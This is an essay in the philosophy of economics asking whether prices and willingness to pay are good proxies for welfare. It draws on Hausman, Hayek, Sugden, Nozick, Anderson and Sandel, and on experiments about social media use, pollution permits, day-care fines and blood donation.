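Fumagalli thinks people are rarely so inconsistent that economists can learn nothing this way. He may be right, but this defends informed preferences, not prices. A shop sells the $4 box if it is at eye level, and records the sale like any other. To work out the shopper's informed preference, economists need other evidence, such as where she looked and whether she understood the label. So even if welfare consists in satisfied informed preferences, what people pay is only a proxy for it.

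### Preferences as evidence

In cost-benefit analysis, economists take willingness to pay as a sign of what people prefer, and satisfied preferences as a measure of welfare. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson defend using preferences to measure welfare. They agree with critics that welfare can't be the same thing as satisfied preferences, because people sometimes prefer what is worse for them. But they think economists only need preferences to be evidence of welfare. Similarly, a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, not the fever itself, and a nurse can use the thermometer without a theory of what fever is.

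The thermometer has to be working, however. Hersch lists the conditions under which Hausman would treat a choice as evidence of what is good for the chooser:

1. The person has true beliefs about the available options.
2. The person is a competent judge of what will do them good.
3. The person is choosing with their own good in mind.

When all three conditions hold, the option a person chooses is probably better for them than the ones they turned down, whether welfare is pleasure, satisfied desire or something else. The arsenic drinker fails the first condition and the contented beggar fails the second. The woman who gave away her sandwich fails the third, and so does the smoker, who isn't doing what she thinks best for herself.

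An economist has to know when the conditions hold, which seems to require a theory of welfare after all. Hausman answers that platitudes are enough. Everyone agrees that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse, and economists can rely on such agreement while philosophers argue about the rest. In *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2011) even says that welfare economics presupposes no theory of welfare.

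Defenders of the evidential view accept that willingness to pay is a proxy for what is good for people, so their dispute with critics is about how good the proxy is and in which markets. The conditions for it to be reliable probably hold well for bread and haircuts, which people buy often and can judge within days. They probably hold less well for funerals and pensions. People buy a funeral in distress and a pension decades before they need it, and hardly anyone buys either often enough to learn from mistakes. Even where the conditions hold, a high bid may reflect a high income, so willingness to pay is better for ranking options for one buyer than for comparing one buyer's gain with another's.

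Sarch (2015) thinks nobody has shown that the proxy is good enough. In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, he objects that Hausman and McPherson still need to argue that self-interested preferences are sufficiently reliable evidence of welfare, or at least the best available. A manufacturer can check a thermometer against water at a known temperature. To check preferences in the same way, an economist would need an independent measure of welfare, which is hard to choose without a theory of what welfare is. According to Fumagalli, Hausman has also acknowledged that people often fail to meet all the conditions at once.

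### When two measures disagree

Hersch grants that preferences can be evidence of welfare, but objects that the same argument supports other measures. It is also a platitude that people can usually tell how well their own lives are going, so surveys of life satisfaction count as evidence too. Statistics on life expectancy and literacy also count. These other measures have faults. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being much happier with their lives as a whole. Such faults make the measures fallible evidence, as preferences are too.

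This matters when the measures conflict. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman had patients report their pain during a colonoscopy, and later asked them about the procedure as a whole. The length of the procedure had almost no correlation with their later answers (0.03), while the average of the worst pain and the pain over the last three minutes had a correlation of 0.67.

A patient who judges a procedure by the average of its worst and final levels of pain can prefer more pain to less. Suppose one procedure involves seven minutes of pain at level 4 and then three minutes at level 8. A second is identical but goes on for three more minutes at level 2. The second involves more total pain (58 units against 52, multiplying level by minutes), but the patient prefers it because its average of worst and final pain is 5 rather than 8.

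This patient prefers the worse procedure if welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, but perhaps not if welfare is getting what one prefers. An economist who takes no position on what welfare is therefore cannot say which measure to believe. Hersch concludes that such an economist has to adopt a theory of welfare, choose a measure for practical reasons, or give up trying to promote welfare through policy. Respect for people's autonomy may be an excellent reason to go by their preferences, but it isn't a reason to think that preferences measure welfare better than a survey does.

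### Four weeks without Facebook

Large social media platforms charge their users nothing, so economists measure what a platform is worth to someone by the smallest payment they would accept to give it up. People generally ask for a lot, and estimates of a single platform's value to all its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being. Many continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended.

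*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that giving up Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. This is a small effect, enough to move a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile if well-being follows a bell curve. But if the payments people ask for in return for giving up Facebook measured welfare correctly, doing so should have made them worse off, and they reported being slightly better off. That doesn't prove that the payments mismeasure welfare, since people may reasonably care about keeping up with the news or with distant friends even if it does nothing for their mood.

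### Setting limits on oneself

One explanation for the mismatch is that people use social media more than they think they should. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

For three weeks, researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of social media apps. Those participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than a control group. This is evidence that social media is habit-forming, but a habit can be harmless or even useful.

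In the second, more telling test, some participants could use the app to set themselves daily time limits that took effect the next day. They weren't paid to do so, but 89% did. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and on average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. People who expected to follow their own plans would have no reason to pay for it. Many of these users therefore seem to fail the evidential view's third condition, because at the moment of use they aren't doing what they judge best.

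Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimate that people would use social media 31% (48 minutes a day) less if they had no self-control problems. The effect was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The participants had answered advertisements on Facebook, and a guided survey helped them choose their limits, so a limit that people had to find in a settings menu would probably reduce use by less.

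Allcott and colleagues also estimate that overuse costs each person about $4.62 every three weeks, or some $20 billion a year across 254 million American users. This is well below the $50 billion or more that a single platform is supposedly worth to its users, so they say that people can overuse a product and still gain a lot from it. But the larger figure comes from the payments people ask for to give up the platform, and the dispute is over whether those payments measure a benefit.

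### Using a platform and wishing it away

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) found a reason to distrust those payments that doesn't depend on weak will. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, they surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then repeated the question, telling students to assume that the other participants at their university had also been asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much each student would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants deactivate together.

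The students had a reason to answer carefully. The researchers would draw a sum at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it, so anyone who exaggerated might miss a payment they would have accepted. The average answers from current users were as follows.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others have been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
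| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

The average TikTok user would therefore want $55 to leave TikTok, and would pay $24 for everyone, themselves included, to leave it. Both answers can be rational. Write *u*(1, *X*) for a student's well-being as a user when a share *X* of other students use the platform, and *u*(0, *X*) for the same student's well-being as a non-user. The two measures are then:

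value of having an account = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the platform existing = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

Economists usually assume that non-users are unaffected by how many others join, so *u*(0, *X*) equals *u*(0, 0) and the two values are the same. Here they differ by $79. Taken at face value, this means that being the only student without TikTok is $79 worse, over four weeks, than being on a campus where nobody has it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap. They asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they stayed. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. Among students not on TikTok, 83% would pay something for the others to leave it.

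The size of the effect is uncertain. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may dislike social media more than most. The answers also depend on the question. By the money measure, 60% of TikTok users would be better off if everyone on campus quit for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57% respectively. A general dislike of phones or technology companies doesn't seem to explain the results, because students put a large positive value on the existence of map apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

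A student who stays on TikTok may satisfy all of Hausman's conditions. Staying is good evidence that the student is better off on TikTok than left out of it, but no evidence that the student is better off because TikTok exists. Students who would prefer a campus without TikTok cannot show that preference by buying something else, because nobody sells such a campus.

### Akerlof and Shiller on exploiting weakness

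Firms can profit from these gaps between what people will pay for and what is good for them. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that firms in competitive markets reliably will. No supermarket checkout queue stays much shorter than the others for long, because shoppers move to it. Similarly, no chance to profit from a buyer's weakness stays open for long, because if one firm is too scrupulous to take it, another will. Akerlof and Shiller's examples include Cinnabon, a chain that sells very large cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping centres, where passers-by can smell them baking.

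A traveller might be willing to pay $1 in the morning to avoid walking past an airport bakery, and $6 that afternoon for a roll at the gate. Both sums are willingness to pay, but the bakery collects only the $6. Akerlof and Shiller imagine that each shopper has a monkey on their shoulder, whose tastes the shopper acts on in weak moments. In their view, the first welfare theorem still applies, but competition then efficiently satisfies the monkey's preferences instead of the shopper's.

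Some firms may profit even from customers who aren't giving in to a weakness. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't own its product. An iPhone shows messages from other iPhones in blue bubbles and messages from Android phones in green ones, so its users can see who lacks an iPhone. Some teenagers may buy one to avoid the stigma, even though it is no better as a phone.

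Akerlof and Shiller's argument shows that exploitation will appear wherever it is profitable, but not how much of the economy consists of it. The same logic predicts that firms will sell people protection from their weaknesses, and they do. Apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen make users wait a moment before a tempting app opens. The best reply to Akerlof and Shiller, however, is to ask how anyone can tell which tastes are what they call "monkey-on-the-shoulder" tastes and which reflect what is good for the person.

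### Who judges better than the buyer?

Even if buyers' mistakes make willingness to pay a poor proxy for what is good for them, defenders of consumer choice can reply that an official's judgement might be no better. Hayek's point about local knowledge, such as knowing which machines are idle, also applies to people's own tastes. A shopper knows things about her mornings and her digestion that no official could collect. Officials also face pressure from lobbyists and elections, and they don't have to live with what they choose for other people.

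The American economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that someone who means to save for retirement and then spends the money has two conflicting preferences, and that an economist who calls the spending a mistake has assumed that the preference for saving is the true one. They think economists often have no way to tell, because only the person concerned can weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. Fumagalli replies that this assumes an extreme view of welfare, on which a person's own judgement cannot be wrong. That seems a fair reply to the claim that there is nothing to be mistaken about, but it gives an official no way to work out how much a stranger ought to save.

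The experiment with time limits suggests that part of the answer is to let buyers judge for themselves, at a calmer moment, what is good for them. Allcott and colleagues left participants to decide how much Instagram was good for them, and about 42% said they had no wish to change how much they used their phones. Plans made in advance can also be mistaken, since someone who plans to work all weekend may be right to spend it with friends instead. That is an argument for limits that people can lift after a short delay, by which time the temptation may have passed.

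Allcott and colleagues propose a similar test for platform design. A feature is engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time in future, and addictive if they would choose in advance not to have it. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so a company that measures only time can't distinguish them. Allcott and colleagues say researchers need to do more work on telling them apart. In March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

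Asking people in advance works less well for children, who may not have settled views about how much social media is good for them. Limiting one's own phone use also doesn't free anyone from a product market trap, because they would still be left out. Some American parents have dealt with both problems without waiting for an official to decide what is good for their children. In a campaign called Wait Until 8th, they promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The promise takes effect only when at least ten families from the same school and year have signed.

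## Can a market fail at a goal that nobody gave it?

The parents who signed the Wait Until 8th promise had a purpose, so they can later ask whether the promise worked. It is harder to ask this of the market in children's phones, because nobody set it up to achieve anything, although parents, phone makers and network operators have purposes of their own. Some defenders of markets conclude that the complaint about proxies is mistaken. They argue that a proxy stands in for a goal, so if a market has no goal, its prices and profits aren't proxies.

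### Hayek's catallaxy

Hayek blamed part of the confusion on the word "economy". A farm is an economy in the strict sense, because the farmer allocates its land, money and labour under a single plan and decides which aims matter most. A country's market order contains millions of such economies, but its members have no common ranking of aims. Hayek (1968) proposed keeping the word for arrangements that serve specified ends and calling the market a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb that meant both to exchange and to turn an enemy into a friend.

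In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek regarded the lack of a common ranking of aims as the market's great merit. People can trade without agreeing on aims, or even knowing what the other person wants the goods for, whereas people who can cooperate only by agreeing on aims have reason to fight when they disagree. A paper mill can supply both a church and a society of atheists. Hayek accepted that people in a market sometimes help others achieve things they would disapprove of if they knew.

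He concluded that people can act justly or unjustly, but that the incomes resulting from millions of trades are neither, because nobody intended or foresaw them. He compared the market to a game of skill and luck, in which players can insist that nobody cheats but not that the most deserving player wins. He thought "social justice" has a meaning only in something like an army, where somebody decides what each member does.

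Hayek acknowledged that markets reconcile people's aims without "assuring that the more important comes before the less important", since there is no single order of importance. He also admitted that judging the importance of a demand by the price offered is circular, because the price depends on incomes and incomes depend on the market. Anyone who accepts this can't claim that a dose of medicine sold to the higher bidder went to the person who needed it more. Hayek claimed instead that firms competing on cost tend to produce as much as possible of whatever mix of goods people's incomes lead them to demand.

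But people can judge an outcome that nobody intended. A flood is bad for a village even though nobody designed it, and if the villagers could have built a dam and didn't, they made a choice. Legislators choose the rules of property, contract and inheritance, and can often predict roughly who will do badly under them. Hayek answered that rules work only if people apply them consistently, as when a judge ignores sympathetic facts that the law treats as irrelevant. He may be right, but this is a claim about the effects of rules, so it needs evidence.

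### Buchanan and Nozick on how outcomes come about

In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, the economist James Buchanan denied that a best allocation of goods exists before people trade. In his view, people find out what they will choose by choosing, rather than bringing a finished set of preferences to market, so even an omniscient designer couldn't duplicate the result. He thought that even defenders of markets conceded too much when they said that market patterns look like the work of such a designer. The comparison implies that a designer who knew everyone's tastes could work out the best allocation, and that markets are a convenient way of reaching it. Buchanan wanted economists to stop treating markets as a means to efficiency.

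If Buchanan is right, critics can't fault a market for missing the best allocation, and its defenders can't use the first welfare theorem to praise it for reaching one. People can still judge the result afterwards, just as they can say that a conversation wasted an evening even though nobody could have written it down beforehand. A shopper who discovers her taste for a cereal by buying it may also discover that she regrets the purchase.

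The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), judged what people own by how they came to own it. People hold something justly, under his historical principle, if they fairly acquired it when nobody owned it, or if someone entitled to it voluntarily transferred it to them. He imagined a million basketball fans who each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, a star player of the time. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick thought nobody has grounds for complaint if the fans were entitled to their money. The tyrant who took Derek's book, however, holds it unjustly under this principle, because Derek never agreed to part with it.

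Nozick's principle applies whether or not basketball is worth watching, so Chamberlain's earnings aren't a proxy for anything. But it justifies real fortunes only if their histories are free of injustice, and many include theft, conquest or slavery. Nozick accepted that past injustices call for correction, but said little about how to correct them. Hayek would generally have left such injustices uncorrected unless they were clear and recent. Even a history without injustice shows only that buyers were entitled to spend their money as they did, not that they spent it well.

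### Sugden's opportunity criterion

Robert Sugden has stated this kind of defence most precisely. He doubts that people have consistent preferences behind their choices, and he explains in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that he started with a hunch that the presumption in favour of markets could survive without them. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he based that presumption on the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value.

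Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, applies the criterion to an economy in which people exchange things they already own. An arrangement for trading satisfies it if two conditions hold:

1. The choices people make are possible in combination, so that nobody chooses to buy a box of cereal that nobody chooses to sell.
2. Any other feasible combination of trades is either open to them or plainly worse for at least one person than a deal that person can already make. "Plainly worse" means the same goods and less money.

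Suppose that Ann has a box of cereal and Ben has $5. If the law forbids them to trade, the arrangement fails, because they might both want to exchange the box for $3 and neither can already get a better deal. Now suppose that each is free to trade at $3 or not at all, and both choose to trade. This arrangement passes, because for each exchange it rules out, one of them can already do better. Trading at $3 is better for Ben than trading at $4 and better for Ann than trading at $2. The arrangement also rules out giving the other person money for nothing, but the giver is better off keeping it.

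Sugden proves that every competitive equilibrium passes the test, and also a stronger one that applies to every smaller group as well as to the whole economy. As the number of traders grows without limit, competitive equilibria become the only arrangements that pass the stronger test. These results resemble the standard welfare theorems, but they don't require anyone's choices to be consistent, so they hold even if Ben would pay more for the same cereal on a higher shelf.

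It also doesn't matter whether the cereal is good for Ben. The traveller who gives in and buys a cinnamon roll at the airport had an opportunity, took it and is responsible for doing so. Sugden doesn't use willingness to pay as evidence of welfare, so he avoids the objection that it is weak evidence. He does give markets a standard, though, and an economy in which the law forbids trade fails to meet it.

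The standard may be too easy to meet. The average student who uses TikTok would pay $24 for everyone on campus to quit. Sugden's model leaves out how one person's choices affect others, but by its logic the students lack nothing, since each is already free to leave. *Taking psychology seriously*, a critique that draws on a psychological theory of self-determination, calls the standard a step in the right direction but insufficient.

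Opportunity also needs a measure. The criterion does not take distribution into account, so an economy can meet it whether Ann starts with nearly everything or with half. Deciding which of these economies gives people more opportunity requires comparing the options Ann gains with those Ben loses. Sugden rejects the obvious method of valuing each person's set of options by its size and adding up the values. Options open to each person separately may not be open to everyone at once, just as any one depositor can empty a bank account today but all of them cannot. Counting options also rates twenty similar cereals above a bus and a train. So anyone who claims that markets give people more opportunity has to say which options are worth having, or use a proxy such as average income or the number of products on sale.

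### Freedom for people without money

Defenders who value markets for the freedom they allow also have to say who gets it. G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, set out an argument that many people on the right accept:

1. Only interference by other people reduces freedom, and lack of means does not.
2. People who lack money lack means, but they don't face interference.
3. So poverty does not reduce freedom.

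If poverty doesn't reduce freedom, and the main task of government is to protect freedom, then relieving poverty is not part of that task. The political philosophers Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls accepted the first premise but rejected the conclusion. In *Freedom and Money*, Cohen rejects the premise, arguing that people without money are subject to interference. A woman who can't afford to visit her sister in Glasgow is able to board the train, but the conductor will put her off it. If she takes a sweater from a department store without paying, somebody will stop her at the door. Money removes this interference. An airline turns away a passenger without a ticket just as effectively as the state turns away one without a passport.

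Every system of property gives some people freedoms that it denies to others, so Cohen doesn't claim that this makes capitalism worse than the alternatives. If anyone could take the sweater, the shop would be less free to sell it. But he does show that a defender of markets can't avoid questions about distribution by appealing to freedom. The defender might reply that stopping a thief doesn't reduce the thief's freedom, because the thief had no right to the sweater. But this defines freedom as not having one's rights violated, so the defender must first justify property rights without appealing to freedom. *Freedom, money and justice as fairness* (2017) argues that a modified version of Cohen's point also threatens Rawls's theory, which guarantees everyone equal basic liberties but lets the worth of those liberties vary with wealth.

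The British philosopher John O'Neill doubts that absence of interference is enough. His book *The Market* (1998) examines where the boundaries of markets should lie, and much of it is an argument with Hayek. According to *Freedom and Markets* (2005), O'Neill thinks Hayek confused independence from another person's arbitrary will with acting for reasons and purposes of one's own. Someone who sets a daily limit on Instagram and then scrolls past it isn't obeying anybody, but isn't following their own plan either.

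O'Neill also denies that political institutions should be neutral between different ideas of the good, according to a review of *The Market* in a journal of Hayek's Austrian school. For him, a market's lack of a common ranking isn't automatically a merit. Hayek could reply that a state with an official ranking will impose it on people who disagree. That is a serious danger if the state ranks everything, but a town can decide to keep its library out of the market without ranking everything else.

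Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist and fierce opponent of socialism, accepted that money can't measure the value of some things. A review of *The Economy of the Earth*, a book on environmental policy, quotes his example of an old building, whose appraisal has to ignore its beauty and history except where they bring in money. Mises still thought prices were useful, because people can compare the building with what it costs to keep. If a developer offers $2 million for the site, the town learns what it gives up by refusing, but its residents still have to judge whether the building is worth that much.

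### Sales as evidence and prosperity as a goal

The defences of markets that don't assume a goal work best for people who never claim that market outcomes are good. If a cereal executive says his bestseller must be good for people because so many of them buy it, he is offering sales as evidence of benefit. He can't use Hayek's argument to defend himself, because if a market outcome can't be called unjust when nobody intended it, it can't be called just either.

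Hayek saw this in the case of incomes. He regretted that popular writers such as Samuel Smiles and Horatio Alger defended free enterprise by claiming that it regularly rewards the deserving, and he feared that the public knew no other defence. Yet he also wrote that "doing what in fact most benefits others" secures the best reward. This treats pay as a measure of benefit, which his own remarks about incomes and prices should have made him doubt. A doctor who treats the rich can do less good than one who treats the poor and still earn more.

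Hayek also appealed to prosperity. He called the market a "wealth-creating game" and thought that laws should aim to improve the chances of anyone picked at random. He suggested comparing societies by asking where people would place their children if a lottery decided the children's position. Someone who admired the life of a landed aristocrat would probably still choose an industrial society once they realised that their child was much more likely to become a farm labourer than an aristocrat.

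Improving everyone's chances is a goal, and a market order could fail at it. Hayek said that nobody could put numbers on these chances, which makes failure hard to detect. Suppose everyone in one society earns $40,000, while in another nine people in ten earn $50,000 and the tenth person earns $5,000. The second has a higher average and is better for most people, but a cautious parent might choose the first for a child. Hayek also claimed that economic growth over two centuries had raised the lowest incomes proportionately more than higher ones. When he cites this in the market's favour, he uses income as a proxy for people's chances. Income may well be a good proxy, but he can no longer say the market has no goal.

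### A market in pollution permits

Governments sometimes create a market for a stated purpose. In 1990 the US Congress passed a law to reduce acid rain by cutting annual sulphur dioxide emissions to ten million tons below their 1980 level. Power plants received permits that each allowed one ton of emissions, and plants that cut their emissions cheaply could sell spare permits to plants with higher costs. This trading was meant to achieve the cut at the lowest cost.

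A ton of sulphur dioxide does more harm upwind of a city than upwind of a desert. In an invented example, two plants, one in the east and one in the west, each emit 100 tons and receive permits for 50. Cutting a ton costs the eastern plant $600 and the western plant $200. Each ton from the eastern plant does $2,000 of harm, compared with $500 for each ton from the western plant.

| | No trading | Trading ton for ton | Trading by harm |
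|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern emissions | 50 tons | 100 tons | 37.5 tons |
| Western emissions | 50 tons | 0 tons | 100 tons |
| Cost of the cuts | $40,000 | $20,000 | $37,500 |
| Harm from what remains | $125,000 | $200,000 | $125,000 |

If the plants can trade ton for ton, the western plant stops emitting and sells its 50 permits to the eastern one. At $400 a permit, each plant gains $10,000. Total emissions are still 100 tons, as the law requires, but the harm rises by $75,000.

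In the last column, the government lets one eastern permit cover four tons in the west, because four western tons do as much harm as one eastern ton. The eastern plant now makes all the cuts. The harm is the same as without trading, and the cost is slightly lower. But total emissions rise to 137.5 tons, so an official who looked only at tonnage would think the better scheme had failed.

The plants in this example behave like people in Hayek's catallaxy. They pursue their own ends, trade only when both gain, and don't need to care about acid rain. But the government had a goal before anybody traded, and it used tons as a proxy for harm. Hayek might say that the lawmakers failed and the market didn't. That is fair, since the remedy is to change the rules, but the same is true of Hanoi's rat bounty, where people also did what the government paid them to do. Similarly, if a government tries to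 improve teaching by making schools compete for pupils, the number of pupils a school attracts is a proxy for how well it teaches.

Governments partly create many markets in this way. Nobody planned the market in medicines, but lawmakers allow patents on new drugs to encourage useful research. A company can still earn a large profit from a patent on a drug that is hardly better than an old one, and in that case the patent system has failed to do what lawmakers intended.

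### When "proxy" is the right word

Prices, profits or sales are a proxy when somebody uses them to judge or reward progress towards an aim that can be stated without mentioning them. The aim can belong to a legislature that creates a market, a voter who supports free trade because it makes people better off and then looks at GDP to see whether it has, or an executive who cites sales to show that a cereal is good for people. If "good" just means whatever people buy, sales always track it, but then high sales are no evidence that a product is good in any other sense.

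The word "proxy" doesn't fit the view that people should be free to trade even if that freedom makes them worse off. Nozick and Buchanan hold views close to this one. Anyone who holds such a view can't also cite growth or popular products as proof that the market works, unless they add an aim that growth and popularity are supposed to serve.

Critics of a market don't always need to call its results a proxy failure. Someone who thinks a sugary cereal is bad for children can say so without showing that anybody meant the cereal market to be good for them. To call this a proxy failure, the critic would have to show that somebody was relying on the cereal's sales or profits as a sign that children were eating well.

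## Does pricing something change how people judge its worth?

More accurate prices wouldn't satisfy critics who say that markets displace people's own judgement. A town's residents might find it easier to stop asking whether their old library was worth keeping if they knew exactly what a developer would pay for it.

Some of these critics predict how people will behave once something has a price, and experiments can test their predictions. Others claim that buying and selling is the wrong way to treat certain goods, which might be true no matter how people behave.

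### Use, respect and love

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. Someone who values a cereal bowl for its use will happily replace it with another that works as well. Someone who respects a colleague accepts limits on how to treat her, even when they are inconvenient. A parent who loves a child cares about that child in particular, and wouldn't exchange him for a more talented one.

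Anderson thought that market norms suit things people value for their use. A buyer doesn't have to explain why she wants a bowl, can keep it to herself, and can shop elsewhere if she dislikes it. The same norms would ruin a friendship, and they fit badly with public decisions, where citizens owe one another reasons. Anderson therefore wanted to keep some goods out of the market, which she defended as a way to protect freedom. Her critic Jason Brennan quotes her as wanting "spheres that embody these different modes of valuation" in the Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015).

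People buy dogs and love them, so paying for something doesn't determine how the buyer will value it. Anderson's view can allow for this, because it concerns the norms people follow in dealing with the dog. An owner who would sell the dog to anyone who offered more than the cost of a replacement is treating it as a replaceable object, like a bowl.

In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens described commensuration as turning differences of quality into differences of amount. An official who compares a valley with a dam has to list what each provides, choose a unit, convert the items into it and add up the results. The valley and the dam then differ only in their totals, and anything that couldn't be expressed in that unit is left out.

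Espeland studied a plan for a dam near Phoenix, Arizona, that would have flooded most of a Yavapai reservation. Planners could estimate what the land was worth and offer compensation. But many of the Yavapai regarded the land as part of who they were and objected to pricing it at all, so a higher offer would not have met their objection. Espeland and Stevens did not think commensuration, or measuring different things in a common unit, was always harmful. It lets outsiders check an official's reasoning, and a valley that isn't assigned a value may be treated as worth nothing in the final calculation.

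### Sandel's adoption auction

The political philosopher Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), separates two objections to selling things. The first is that a sale can be unfair. A poor man who sells a kidney may do it out of desperation, a worry that would fade in a society where nobody was desperate. The second is that a sale can corrupt the good, an objection that would apply even among equals. He argues that auctioning children for adoption "would express and promote the wrong way of valuing them", even if the buyers treated the children well.

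An auction might "express" the wrong attitude because of what people in a particular culture take a sale to mean, but it "promotes" that attitude only if it changes how people think or behave.

Brennan and his fellow philosopher Peter Jaworski have attacked three versions of the claim about expression: that selling something shows that the seller sees it only as a means, that a sale is disrespectful whatever the seller thinks, and that money makes a relationship cold and distant. They reply that the meaning of money is a convention, like the meaning of the word "cat", and that people can change a convention that does harm. For example, patients suffer needlessly if their culture sees anaesthesia as a sign of contempt for God's will, and orphans have to rely on charity if it sees life insurance as a sign of wanting to profit from death.

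Brennan and Jaworski apply this to kidneys by asking readers to imagine a market that works as its supporters hope, ending the shortage and saving hundreds of thousands of lives a year without exploiting anyone or sending organs to the wrong patients. If the only remaining complaint is that selling a kidney shows disrespect for the body, they think the culture should revise its idea of disrespect. They add that individuals may justifiably ignore a convention that is too hard to change.

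They seem right about some of Sandel's smaller examples. He thinks a gift of money lacks the attentiveness of a traditional present, but an envelope of cash is itself a traditional present at Chinese weddings.

Other philosophers deny that objections to markets rest mainly on convention. Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, accepts that the symbolism of markets varies between cultures and matters less than the benefits markets can bring, but replies that many critics object to a buyer's or seller's attitude towards a good, not to a symbol. A man who would trade his friend for a more useful one has the wrong attitude to friendship, whether or not his neighbours find it insulting. According to *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*, the objections depend on what particular goods mean to people, not on what markets mean. Jonker describes a further reply, by Booth, that part of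 a price's meaning isn't a convention. Anyone who accepts the comparison that a market price offers thereby communicates that the good can be compared with others, which many of the Yavapai refused to accept.

Brennan and Jaworski limit their reply to cases where nothing is wrong with a sale except what it expresses. If paying for something leads people to supply less of it or look after it less well, that bad consequence counts against the market by their own test. So we need evidence about what people do to tell whether prices promote a worse way of valuing things.

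### Late parents in Haifa

Crowding out happens when introducing a payment or a fine weakens a moral or social motive. The best-known example comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, which reports an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. Then six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Day care usually cost about 1,400 shekels a month.

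Within a few weeks, lateness at those six centres had settled at roughly twice its original level. There was no such change at the four centres without a fine. The six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents went on arriving just as late.

In Gneezy and Rustichini's best-known interpretation, parents came to see the fine as the price of a service. Suppose a mother feels bad enough about keeping the teacher waiting that she is late only when the extra time is worth more than 25 shekels to her. If a 10-shekel fine replaces that feeling, she will be late whenever the time is worth more than 10. A 40-shekel fine would make her more punctual than she was with no fine. Crowding out can therefore make a small incentive worse than none, but a large enough incentive can still work.

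Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that involves no change in anyone's morals. Parents may not have known what the centre would do about repeated lateness, and some may have feared losing their place. They then learned from the fine that the worst they faced was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the centre abolished the fine. On either explanation, a price changed behaviour in a way that a simple theory of incentives wouldn't predict. But the researchers only counted arrivals, so they couldn't tell whether parents had come to value the teachers' time less.

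### Paying for blood

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss, a British researcher on social policy, compared Britain, where blood donors received no payment, with the United States, where many did. He argued that payment would reduce the supply of blood by discouraging people who gave out of altruism, and lower its quality because donors who needed the money had a reason to hide an illness. The philosopher David Archard later argued, similarly, that selling blood changes the meaning of donating it, because people come to see donated blood as having a monetary value too.

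Titmuss's evidence about supply was weak because Britain and the United States differed in many ways besides payment. The economist Kenneth Arrow also asked why a right to sell blood should make anyone less willing to give it.

Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson's *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008) tested Titmuss's argument that payment could discourage people from giving blood. They asked 262 Swedish students to take the health examination required of new donors. Some were offered nothing, some 50 kronor (about $7), and some a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a charity. Among women, 52% agreed without payment and only 30% with it, but 53% agreed when they could give the money away. Payment had no significant effect on men. The result for women fits Titmuss's argument, but the group was small and had agreed only to an examination, not yet to a donation.

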